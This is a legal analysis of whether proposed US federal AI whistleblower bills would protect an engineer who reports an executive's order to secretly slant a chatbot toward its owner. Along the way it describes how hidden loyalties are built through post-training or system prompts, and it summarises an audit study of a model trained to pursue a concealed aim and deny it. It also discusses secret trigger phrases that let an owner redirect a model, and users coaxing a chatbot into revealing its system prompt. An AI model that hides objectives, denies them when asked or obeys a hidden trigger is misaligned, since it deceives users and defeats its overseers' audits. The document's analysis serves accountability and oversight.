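# Would Proposed Federal AI Whistleblower Law Protect Someone Who Reports a Hidden Loyalty in an AI Model?

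## The federal bills and the hidden order they would have to cover

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a proposed United States law that would forbid employers to punish workers who report certain dangers or offences connected with artificial intelligence. Members of both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, as S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House of Representatives. By early December 2026 neither bill had become law. An AI model has a hidden loyalty if it is built to favour its owner's interests and the owner conceals this from its users. The question is whether the bill would protect an employee who learned that executives had ordered such a loyalty and reported it.

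The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) might protect someone who reports a hidden loyalty, but its wording leaves much room for argument. It does not mention hidden loyalties or anything close to them. It protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which is roughly a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI, but an owner who builds a hidden loyalty into his own model has not lost it to anyone. Coverage depends mainly on a second protected category, the "AI violation". This is either a breach of federal law connected with AI (the federal-law limb) or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI (the danger limb). An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected if she reasonably believed that she was reporting something on the statute's list. Believing only that the order was dishonest or unethical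 is not enough.

### How a model comes to favour its owner

Developers first train the language model behind a chatbot to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but does not settle how it answers. They shape its answers in a later stage called post-training. Staff write or collect sample answers, people or other models compare alternative answers and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the favoured ones more likely. Developers use this process to make a model polite or to have it refuse dangerous requests, but it works the same way for any preference. If the people who set the marking criteria consistently prefer answers that flatter the owner, the model will drift towards flattering him, and the finished product need not contain a written instruction to do so.

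A quicker method is to use the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation and that users usually do not see. Adding a sentence there can change how a deployed model answers without any retraining, and deleting the sentence undoes the change. This method is also easier to catch, because users sometimes coax a chatbot into repeating its system prompt, and any employee who can open the file can read it. A tendency that comes from post-training is stored in the model's numerical parameters, and nobody can find it just by reading them.

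Whichever method the company uses, a user sees one answer at a time. A chatbot that calls a businessman a visionary may have a built-in bias, may reflect opinions that were common in its training text, or may be right. To show that the model favors the company's owner, an outsider would have to ask the same questions about the owner and comparable people many times, because answers vary from one attempt to the next. Even clear favoritism would not prove that the company intended it, since training could also produce it by accident. Asking the model would not settle the question, because its account of its own training is unreliable and developers can train it to deny having a particular aim.

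In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions published an experiment on this difficulty, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to produce whatever the automated scoring system used in training was supposed to overrate, such as recipes that included chocolate whether or not it belonged there. They also trained the model not to reveal this aim when questioned. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data all found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies, much as a customer would, and did not find it.

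This evidence is thin because it comes from only four teams and one model, and the model's planted aim had nothing to do with an owner. The teams also knew they were looking for something, which members of the public normally do not. Still, the public has about the same access to a closed commercial chatbot as the fourth team had to its model, and less reason to look.

That leaves the company's own staff as the likely witnesses. The people who write marking criteria, choose sample answers, edit the system prompt or draft the public documentation could come across a plainly worded order to favour the owner, in a message or at a meeting. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, make the general point that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. They add that other ways for government to learn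 about AI, such as prerelease evaluations and third-party audits, are mostly not mandatory in the United States and, when they wrote, were unlikely to become so soon. Even a compulsory safety evaluation would probably concentrate on dangerous abilities, and evaluators don't usually look for a habit of praising the owner.

### The engineer's report

Suppose a privately held company develops a widely used chatbot. Its chief executive tells the post-training team to make the model praise the company's owner and his other businesses and play down criticism of them. He also tells the team to leave the change out of the company's published documentation for the model. An engineer on the team reports the instruction to a federal agency, and the company finds out and fires her. From here on, "the order" means the chief executive's instruction.

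The case is deliberately simple. The order is to slant the model and keep the slant secret. It does not mention an election, the model gives no special advice on medicine or weapons, and no technology leaves the company. The company has no public shareholders. The engineer reports the order to an agency, not a newspaper, and the company fires her for reporting it.

Real employers rarely concede that last point. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The engineer's case leaves out that kind of dispute, so the only question is whether the law covers what she reported.

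### What existing federal law would do for her

Existing federal law probably gives very little protection to someone who reports a hidden loyalty in an AI model. The United States has no general federal statute protecting private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has legislated one sector at a time, usually after the sector became important or caused problems. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists the nuclear industry in 1978, the federal government in 1989, the airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Bullock and Arnold mention railroad workers, whom federal law protects when they report hazardous safety or security conditions. A chatbot developer belongs to none of these sectors.

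The similarly named Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants who expose illegality, waste or corruption in government, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. The AI bill would not amend it. Federal employees are also protected when they report "substantial and specific" dangers, the same phrase the AI bill uses in its danger limb. A civil servant doing the engineer's work could at least argue that her report concerned such a danger, but the engineer cannot use that protection because a private company employs her.

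Two other federal laws could apply only with facts that are missing from her case. Luskin points out that AI employees can sometimes use the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, for instance when a company that is publicly traded or registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) breaks securities law in marketing its technology or seeking investors. The engineer would have to connect the order to a wrong against investors, which is easier to imagine if the company had promised them a neutral product. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and possibly receive a share of the money recovered. A suit would require at least a government customer and a false claim for payment.

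State law offers some protection, at least in California, where much of the industry is based. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold called California's whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for workers at the leading AI companies, but the statute protects only reports of law-breaking. California has since enacted SB 53, but its whistleblower provisions deal with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and an order to flatter a businessman would not come close to being one.

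To show why the gap matters, Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests reveal that its new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the results in public. An employee tells an appropriate agency in confidence and loses her job. Bullock and Arnold doubt she would have any legal recourse today, because it is uncertain whether the company broke any law. The bill would plainly help her, because cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure are a danger to public safety on any reading of that phrase. The engineer has the same problem today, but the bill would not plainly help someone who reports a hidden order to praise the owner.

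### Where the bill came from

The bill grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's agreements with departing employees. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing them to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The terms would have barred them indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions.

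In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help, because those protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. The second complaint bears more directly on hidden loyalties, because a ban on gagging clauses does not protect an employee whose report falls outside the law's definition of wrongdoing.

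Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, has been interested in whistleblowers since the 1980s, when he worked to strengthen the False Claims Act. Luskin reports that in 2024 Grassley's office obtained a letter in which whistleblowers told the head of the SEC that OpenAI's agreements were illegal. They alleged, among other things, that the agreements required workers to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up whistleblower payments. Grassley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the matter, according to the senator's office. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

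Grassley introduced S. 1792 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), so the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, does not control it. The House's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has the same wording. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and it went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.

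Obernolte's sponsorship is surprising because Bullock and Arnold describe him as the driving force behind a provision, attached to the Republican budget bill of 2025, that would have stopped states from regulating AI. It makes more sense given that the whistleblower bill would give companies no new duty except to refrain from retaliating.

*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, lists six organisations that endorsed the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and Encode AI. A coalition of 22 groups later wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs HELP. Their letter, which Senator Chuck Grassley's office published, described past disclosures by technology workers as "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet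 illegal". That is the argument for the danger limb, which helps the engineer only if her order is dangerous in the sense that the bill uses.

### How far the bill has got

In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had enthusiastic support in both parties and little resistance from industry. They also cautioned that federal legislation is hard to pass. By June 2026 the bill had not moved past committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page on an independent bill-tracking site. The page listed the May 2025 referral to committee as the latest action and showed six cosponsors, up from five at the start.

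According to Legal 500, Grassley sought in late September 2026 to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess. This would have bypassed the committee, since the Senate can use that procedure to pass a bill at once, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. Senators were using the procedure heavily at the time. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes a last week before the election campaign in which members of both parties blocked one another's requests, including one to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, though a few uncontroversial bills got through.

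The available accounts do not identify anyone who objected to Grassley's bill. KUNC does not name it among the blocked measures, but lists only some of them. Legal 500, writing on 5 November, describes the September move as an attempt and the bill as still pending. The request for unanimous consent therefore probably failed, but these accounts do not show why. A senator may object because they oppose a bill, want a hearing or an amendment, or are holding up everything that week for an unrelated reason.

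The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it would get a new number and committee referral, and they could change the wording. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so they will take over the chairmanships of HELP and of the House committee. The bill began with equal numbers of senators from each party behind it, so this need not hurt its chances, but its supporters would have to persuade new chairs. Congress could also put similar language in other legislation, and members proposed a whistleblower amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

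### What the text would do

The bill would protect a "covered individual", meaning a current or former employee or independent contractor, from dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting and other discrimination for lawfully reporting an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. The report may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress. Workers may also report to a supervisor, or to a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the misconduct. A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor under the procedure Congress wrote for airline employees, including its rules on the burden of proof. If the Secretary had not decided within 180 days, the worker could sue in a federal district court, where either side could have a jury. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back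 pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an agreement to arbitrate could not block them.

The bill would not make the order unlawful, so the chief executive could repeat it without breaching the bill. The bill offers no reward for reporting, and Bullock and Arnold observe that it does not cover reports to journalists and watchdog groups. It also does not protect an employee merely because the company has broken its own rules. Luskin regards this as the bill's main shortcoming and wants Congress to fix it by widening the definition of an AI violation. Many AI developers publish principles about honesty or neutrality, and an order to slant a model in secret could well contradict them. Under the current text, that would help the engineer only if it also amounted to a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial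 and specific danger.

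## Whether the order is an "AI security vulnerability"

The order is probably not an AI security vulnerability because the company already has the model that its chief executive wants to slant, though some changes to the facts would alter that answer. Whether the engineer relied on this category or on "AI violation", she would need to show that the company's product counts as artificial intelligence under the bill.

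### Whether the product counts as AI

The U.S. Senate bill gives a definition of artificial intelligence in five parts, which in simplified form are:

- (A) an artificial system that works in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that improves by learning from data;
- (B) an artificial system that solves tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication;
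- (C) an artificial system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
- (D) a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- (E) an artificial system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent that plans and makes decisions to reach a goal.

The engineer's chatbot easily meets this definition because it is a neural network that learned from data and it holds conversations. Matching one of the five items is enough, and since the definition only "includes" them, it might cover others too. Congress had already used an almost identical list in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduces that list.

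The difficulty is the term "artificial system", which appears in every part except (D). The bill defines it as any data system, software, application, tool or utility that runs at least partly on machine learning or another form of AI. It excludes a "common commercial product" that has AI embedded in it, and its examples include word processors and map navigation systems. Suppose the company builds its model into a popular word processor as a writing assistant, and the assistant softens criticism of the owner whenever someone drafts an article about him. The company could argue that a word processor is not an artificial system, so the engineer's report had nothing to do with AI.

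The exclusion comes from the Advancing American AI Act, a law about the government's own use of AI, which would explain why the bill refers to an "agency business process" even though it covers employers in general. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), interprets the exclusion for agencies that buy software. Under this guidance, agencies should consider whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A common word processor that uses AI to suggest text or correct grammar would likely fall within the exclusion, but word-processing software that people use mainly for its AI features likely would not.

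Under this test, a stand-alone chatbot is not excluded, because AI is its main purpose. The result for the writing assistant is less clear and could depend on how much of the program's use involves AI. OMB wrote the test for government purchasing, and a court hearing the engineer's case would not have to follow it. But the test is an official interpretation of nearly the same words, and the court would have little other guidance.

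The engineer could reply that she reported a problem with the model, not with the word processor. The exclusion applies to the product that contains the AI, and a model that the company trains on its own servers is arguably not that product. She could also rely on part (D), which does not use the term "artificial system". Post-training is a machine-learning technique, so an order to misuse it concerns AI regardless of which program the model is later built into.

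The company would object that almost every embedded product uses machine learning, so this reading of part (D) would leave the exclusion with no effect. The objection is serious but overstated. The exclusion would still limit "emerging artificial intelligence technology", because the bill defines that term solely as a type of artificial system. An AI security vulnerability can involve only this technology, so part (D) may help an engineer who reports an AI violation in an embedded assistant, but it can't help her show a security vulnerability.

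The law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in June 2025 that the bill would apply to "just about any AI system", without mentioning the exclusion. That description is fair for chatbots but too broad for AI features inside ordinary software.

### What a security vulnerability requires

Under the bill, an AI security vulnerability must be a "failure or lapse in security" that could lead to a person acquiring state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". The bill does not define security. In ordinary use, security fails when a safeguard against unwanted access or interference is missing or does not work. That does not happen when a chief executive instructs the team whose job is to shape the model's answers. The team uses its normal access to make a change the company's leadership wants. The order does hide something from users, which is dishonest but not a security failure.

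Because the definition covers a lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire the technology, the engineer would not have to show that anyone took it or even tried to. If she found the company's model on an unprotected server, she could report it immediately. But the likely result of the order is that users get misleading answers, not that someone acquires the technology.

The technology must also be "emerging", which in the bill means that at least one of the system's performance, complexity or autonomy is comparable to the state of the art or beyond it. The bill does not specify who decides what is "generally considered" state of the art, so the parties would probably argue over published test results and expert opinion. A widely used chatbot does not necessarily qualify, since people also choose chatbots because they are cheap or come with their phones. The comparison applies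 at the time of the lapse, so if a worker's case takes years to reach a court, it would not count against her that the model had since become obsolete.

The last requirement, that a person could acquire the technology, is the hardest for the engineer to meet. The company had the model before the order and still has it. Because the company is legally separate from its owner, she could try to argue that he has acquired something that belongs to it. But he gets only favourable answers, with no copy of the model and no new rights over it. Users do not acquire the model either, since they only receive its replies.

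The phrase "other means" extends the definition beyond ordinary theft. An employee might publish a model by accident, or a rival might trick a contractor into handing it over. Distillation is a less obvious possibility, in which an outsider sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. This transfers some of the original's abilities without copying it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a House bill of October 2026 that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks. It is debatable whether someone who distils a model has "acquired" it under the whistleblower bill, because they end up with an imitation.

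Published summaries of the bill also treat the term as referring to the loss of technology to someone else. Legal 500 describes lapses that may lead to theft, hacking or acquisition by foreign entities, and Fisher Phillips refers to "theft or unauthorized acquisition". These are short guides with no legal authority, but neither suggests that a change in a model's behaviour would qualify.

### Whether taking control counts as acquiring

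The engineer's argument would be strongest if the chief executive had also asked for a secret phrase that let the owner redirect the model whenever he liked. Developers can train a model to behave normally until it receives such a phrase, and then to follow whatever instructions come with it. The engineer could say that this is a lapse in security because it creates a way around the company's own controls. If the phrase leaked, a stranger could direct a leading AI model that millions of people use. She could add that a person can acquire something by gaining control of it, as an investor acquires a company by buying its shares without moving any of its property.

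This argument has some force because someone who secretly controls a widely used model may be more dangerous than someone who has stolen a copy, and it would be odd for a law about AI security to cover only the theft. Courts also sometimes read whistleblower laws broadly because Congress wrote them to protect people.

The word "acquired" is still a serious obstacle. An investor who buys a company's shares gets legal rights that its managers cannot simply cancel, but a stranger with the secret phrase has no rights and no copy of the model, and he loses all his influence once the company retrains it or takes it offline. Someone who bribes a newspaper's editor may control what it prints, but nobody would say he has acquired the newspaper. The bill also specifies that the technology itself, meaning the artificial system, must be acquired, and the ability to influence its answers falls short of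 that.

Congress has also used other language for control without possession. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) for the law governing the federal cybersecurity agency include "malicious cyber command and control", which covers unauthorised remote access to, or use of, an information system. The whistleblower bill's sponsors could likewise have mentioned access or use. A court would probably conclude that a phrase that only steers the model's answers does not let anyone acquire the model.

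### The wider term in cybersecurity law

Existing cybersecurity law's definition of "security vulnerability" is much broader than the AI bill's. It covers any feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, which is a measure that protects a system against an "unauthorized effort" to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A system has confidentiality if outsiders cannot obtain its information, integrity if nobody can improperly alter it, and availability if it keeps working. Stealing a model breaches its confidentiality, while secretly changing how it behaves is a question of integrity. The AI bill's definition leaves out weaknesses in integrity unless they could also let someone acquire the technology.

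The secret phrase would have a good chance of counting as a vulnerability under the cybersecurity definition. If the company has controls over who may give the model standing instructions, a stranger could use the phrase to get past them. The phrase could count even though the stranger never obtains a copy of the model.

The order itself would still be hard to count as an "AI security vulnerability", because the chief executive authorised it. Security controls protect against unauthorised efforts, and the same law defines an "incident" as something that happens "without lawful authority". An instruction from the head of the company to the team responsible for the work does not look unauthorised. The engineer would have a better case if the board had forbidden undisclosed changes to the model and the chief executive had secretly ordered one anyway. Whether users would have agreed to the slant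 is irrelevant under this definition, since they have no authority over the company's systems.

Other recent bills also refer to more than theft. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a September 2026 proposal that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report incidents affecting the security of their models, including sabotage and manipulation as well as theft and espionage. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a plan for voluntary reports of AI "vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws". Neither bill would establish what an earlier bill by different sponsors means, but they show that members of Congress can describe tampering and flaws when they want to cover them.

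Advocates for AI whistleblowers have not focused on this part of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026) propose several changes to what workers may report, including wider coverage of law-breaking and of dangers to the public, but they do not change the definition of a security vulnerability. That makes sense if the definition is meant to address the theft of AI, but it means their amendments would not make the order count as a vulnerability.

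### Changes to the facts that could bring it in

Someone who copies a model's weights (its numerical parameters) can usually run the model on other computers. A secret phrase that makes a chatbot praise the owner does not expose the weights, but a concealed way into the servers that store them could. The order might create one so that, for example, staff at another of the owner's businesses can reach the model directly, and an outsider could find it and copy the weights. If the model is state of the art, the engineer would then be reporting a lapse that could allow someone to acquire it, whatever the chief executive intended.

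The company might reply that there was no lapse because its own chief executive approved the opening. This reply is weaker than it would be in the original case. A company can deliberately choose an insecure arrangement, just as a bank manager can order staff to leave the vault open. The definition covers a "failure or lapse in security" without requiring that it be accidental or contrary to orders.

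**A change made for a foreign state.** The bill covers acquisition by "a foreign entity", but foreign involvement alone is not enough. If a foreign government persuades the company to make its chatbot praise that government's leaders, the model is slanted but the government has not acquired it. The bill could apply if the government also receives the weights or the training code. If the chief executive handed these over willingly, the company would say that it made a deal and suffered no security failure. The engineer could answer that the words "other means" must cover some transfers that are not thefts, and that a secret transfer to a foreign state is an obvious example. Her argument would be stronger if the executive had bypassed the company's rules on who may receive the technology.

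**An unauthorised change by an insider.** Suppose the chief executive gave no order, and an employee who admires the owner altered the model without permission. The engineer discovers the change and sees that nobody had reviewed or noticed it. The slant is still not a vulnerability, but it may be evidence of one. If the employee could alter the model because the company gives too many people full access to the model's files, one of them might also be able to copy the weights and take them to a competitor.

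How the employee made the change would matter a great deal. Editing the system prompt may require access only to a short text file, so the edit would be little evidence that anyone could steal the model. Altering the weights through post-training normally requires access to the weights or to the computers that hold them. The engineer's report would be strongest if it described the weak access controls and explained how someone could use them to steal the model. If she reported only that the chatbot had started to flatter the owner, the company could say that she had reported a bias, not a security lapse.

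## Whether the order breaks federal law

The order may break federal law, but probably only because the company hides the slant. Slanting a model openly would be legal. The engineer's best argument is that the company is deceiving its customers, which section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids. Wire fraud is a weaker argument and works only if the company uses the deception to get people's money. The False Claims Act would matter only if the company sold the model to the government, and campaign finance law only if the company used the model to help a candidate for federal office.

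### What the federal-law limb requires

The federal-law part of the U.S. Senate bill covers "any violation of Federal law, including rules and regulations" that is "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The word "any" includes violations of civil statutes as well as crimes, and "committed during" suggests that the violation need not be about AI. Read literally, the bill would cover a violation such as illegally withholding overtime pay from staff who were writing training examples. The engineer would easily show a connection to AI, since the order concerns the training of a model.

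She would have more trouble showing a violation, because no federal statute in force appears to require a chatbot to be impartial or its developer to disclose whose interests it favours. The Communications Act imposes similar duties on broadcasters, but they don't apply to chatbots. A broadcaster that lets one candidate use its station must generally offer rivals the same opportunity, and it must tell the audience who paid for sponsored material.

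*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 that prevents agencies from compelling vendors to alter their models to favour particular viewpoints. The provision restricts agencies, so a company does not breach it by slanting a model because its own chief executive wants it to.

The timing of the report could also matter. If the engineer reports the order before the company releases the altered model, no customer has yet seen a slanted answer. The bill protects reports of conduct that the worker reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation, and it does not mention conduct that is about to become one. The company could argue that she had reported only a plan, which does not yet violate a law against misleading consumers. It could no longer argue this once the public is using the altered model. The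 argument is also weaker for wire fraud, because a scheme can be wire fraud even if it never succeeds.

### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or buy. The company's motive does not matter, and the FTC does not have to show that any particular consumer was fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains in its comments to the agency.

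The engineer's argument would be simplest if the company advertised its chatbot as unbiased. The FTC has already challenged a similar claim, accusing IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of falsely marketing its product as free of gender and racial bias. It settled the case in January 2025. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) lists IntelliVision among recent cases that raise no new legal difficulty, because a company that makes a specific, checkable claim about its AI must have evidence for it. Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021.

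If the company has never promised neutrality, the engineer could argue that its published documentation is misleading. A seller can often stay silent about its product's faults, but a half-truth may be deceptive. Suppose the documentation describes how the company shaped the model's answers but omits the one change that the chief executive wanted to hide. Readers would get a false impression even if every sentence were true. The company could reply that the omission misled hardly anyone, because most users never open such documents.

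Without an explicit promise or a misleading document, the FTC would have to find an implied claim of neutrality in the company's marketing. Sayyed argues that the FTC would need evidence of that claim, such as surveys of how consumers understand the advertisements, unless the claim is reasonably clear from the advertisements themselves. Many AI slogans, such as "thinking partner" and "an expert in your pocket," would not be enough because they are what lawyers call puffery, vague praise that reasonable buyers do not take literally.

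The company could also argue that reasonable people expect some favouritism. Newspaper readers know that papers may go easy on their owners, and people don't expect a carmaker's website to recommend a rival's cars. But a chatbot usually presents its answers as help for the user, and many users will not know what else its owner controls. Someone who asks for a comparison of three internet providers may not know that the chatbot's owner also owns one of them.

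The order's instruction to play down criticism of the owner's businesses is much easier to call material than its instruction to praise him as a person. A user who asks about a product's safety record and gets an answer that omits its known faults may buy the product as a result. It is unclear that many people would switch chatbots over praise of the owner. "Visionary" is also an opinion, and deception law generally does not treat opinions as true or false.

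This part of the order also resembles disguised advertising, which the FTC has long treated as deceptive. Its 2015 policy statement explains that an advertisement can mislead people simply because they cannot tell that it is one. A chatbot answer that promotes a company on the chatbot owner's orders is close to an unlabelled advertisement. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, says the 2015 statement summed up established law, in contrast to any new FTC statement on AI. The engineer would therefore be relying on an old principle and would not have to define a neutral chatbot. A company could still object that nobody paid for the answer, but the owner stands to gain when the chatbot promotes his own businesses, much as he would if another company paid him for the promotion.

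The separate ban on unfair practices might also apply. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Sayyed thinks answers that a user merely finds politically disagreeable would rarely count as substantial injury. Steering users towards the owner's products fits this test better, since users could lose money. Users might not reasonably be able to avoid the harm even if rival chatbots exist, because they have no reason to switch over a slant they can't see.

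### The FTC's proposed statement on altered outputs

The FTC has proposed a policy that would strengthen the engineer's argument, but it apparently had not adopted it by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. The order directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* puts the deadline at 90 days, which the agency missed by more than three months. The FTC announced a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July 2026 and took comments until 31 July.

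PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* notes that the agency gave no date for a final version. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a podcast for businesses, Anthony DiResta still describes the statement as proposed.

In the draft, the FTC reasons that AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can, so consumers expect answers that serve their own purposes. It concludes that a company that deliberately steers its system towards some other purpose, without adequate disclosure, is likely to deceive them. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that ordinary errors, such as facts that a model invents, do not by themselves violate section 5 under this theory, which targets deliberate design.

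The order fits this reasoning closely, because the chief executive wants the model to serve the owner while users think it is serving them. It is less clear that the FTC had such a case in mind. The FTC (2026) announcement refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives", and most people would not call flattering a businessman an ideology. But the draft's central sentence, quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, refers to steering "toward unexpected objectives" and does not mention ideology. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* summarises the theory in similarly general terms. Sayyed wants the final statement to apply to every undisclosed objective "whatever the objective's content", which would include loyalty to an owner.

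The theory could also help people who work for companies that do not build their own models. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that customers who adapt and deploy another developer's model could face enforcement too. A bank engineer ordered to make a licensed chatbot favour the bank's owner would have much the same argument.

According to PYMNTS, the draft has a practical weakness because the FTC has no test to distinguish a deliberate slant from an honest mistake. The engineer's evidence would do much to solve this problem. Her report would also answer one of Sayyed's doubts. He urges the FTC to consider that enforcement is less necessary when people can easily compare cheap, frequently used products and abandon the bad ones. Comparing products does little to protect users from a slant they cannot easily detect.

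The draft faces serious objections. TechFreedom found in March 2026 that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerns ordinary exaggeration about what an AI tool could do. Sayyed adds that a policy statement cannot create binding duties, and that courts no longer defer to the agency's interpretation of the FTC Act. He also thinks the FTC has assumed what consumers expect. Its main evidence is that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about the model's training.

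The company would probably raise the First Amendment as well. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a private company's choices about which speech to present as expression, but it did not decide whether this applies to training an AI model. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". These objections would be strong if the FTC tried to dictate what the chatbot says about its owner. They are weaker against a charge that the company misled customers about the product, because the Constitution does not protect fraud. A required notice that the company trained its model to favour its owner would also be a plain statement of fact, which the government has more freedom to compel.

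The slant alone would not be illegal under the FTC's theory, because users who are told about it are not deceived. The FTC uses Colorado's AI law as its example of a state forcing companies to alter outputs, but Sayyed argues that a company could alter its model as the law requires and, if it told users, nobody would be deceived. The same is true of the owner's chatbot. The FTC takes this approach to shop prices too. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) describes a draft in which the agency admits that it cannot ban prices based on a shopper's personal data, but argues that failing to disclose the practice may be deceptive. A disclosure has to be prominent to work, so a line about the owner deep in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

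These arguments make deception a reasonable claim. It is strong if the company promised neutrality or the slant promotes the owner's businesses, but much weaker if the company promised nothing and the model only flatters the owner. The FTC may be more interested in the stronger cases. DiResta describes the agency as moving away from theories that burden AI innovation while still pursuing false claims about AI products.

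### Wire fraud

Wire fraud is the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through false statements. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to defraud someone and that the falsehood was material, but they don't have to prove that the victims lost anything. The use of electronic communications is easy to prove here, since a chatbot's answers travel over the internet. The instruction to keep the slant out of the documentation is evidence of an intent to conceal.

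The difficult element to prove is that the scheme aimed to obtain money or property. In Kelly v. United States (2020), officials had closed traffic lanes on a bridge to punish a mayor and lied about the reason. The Supreme Court threw out their convictions because the scheme did not aim to obtain money or property. A chief executive who wants to improve the owner's reputation may be in a similar position. Prosecutors also can't simply argue that users lost the chance to make an informed choice, because the Court held in Ciminelli v. United States (2023) that a person's interest in information needed for economic decisions is not property under this law.

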